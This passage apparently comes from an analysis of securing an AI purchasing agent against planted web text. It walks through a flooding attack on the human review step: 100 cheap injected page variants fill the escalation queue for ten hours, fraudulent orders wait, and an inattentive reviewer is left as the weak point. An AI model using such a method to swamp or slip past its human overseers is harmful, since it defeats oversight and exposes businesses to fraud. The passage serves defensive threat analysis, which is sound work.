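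An attacker can still flood reviewers with escalations. One planted review now takes a reviewer only about two minutes, because all 100 cases arrive as one, but the attacker can plant 100 versions on 100 pages. This would cost $7 at the seven cents per version that Zhou and colleagues estimated for their repository text, and it would fill the review queue for ten hours. Orders from new suppliers, including any fraudulent ones, would wait all day. The thief would then have the best chance of success with an inattentive reviewer, as most of the testers in Anthropic's study were.
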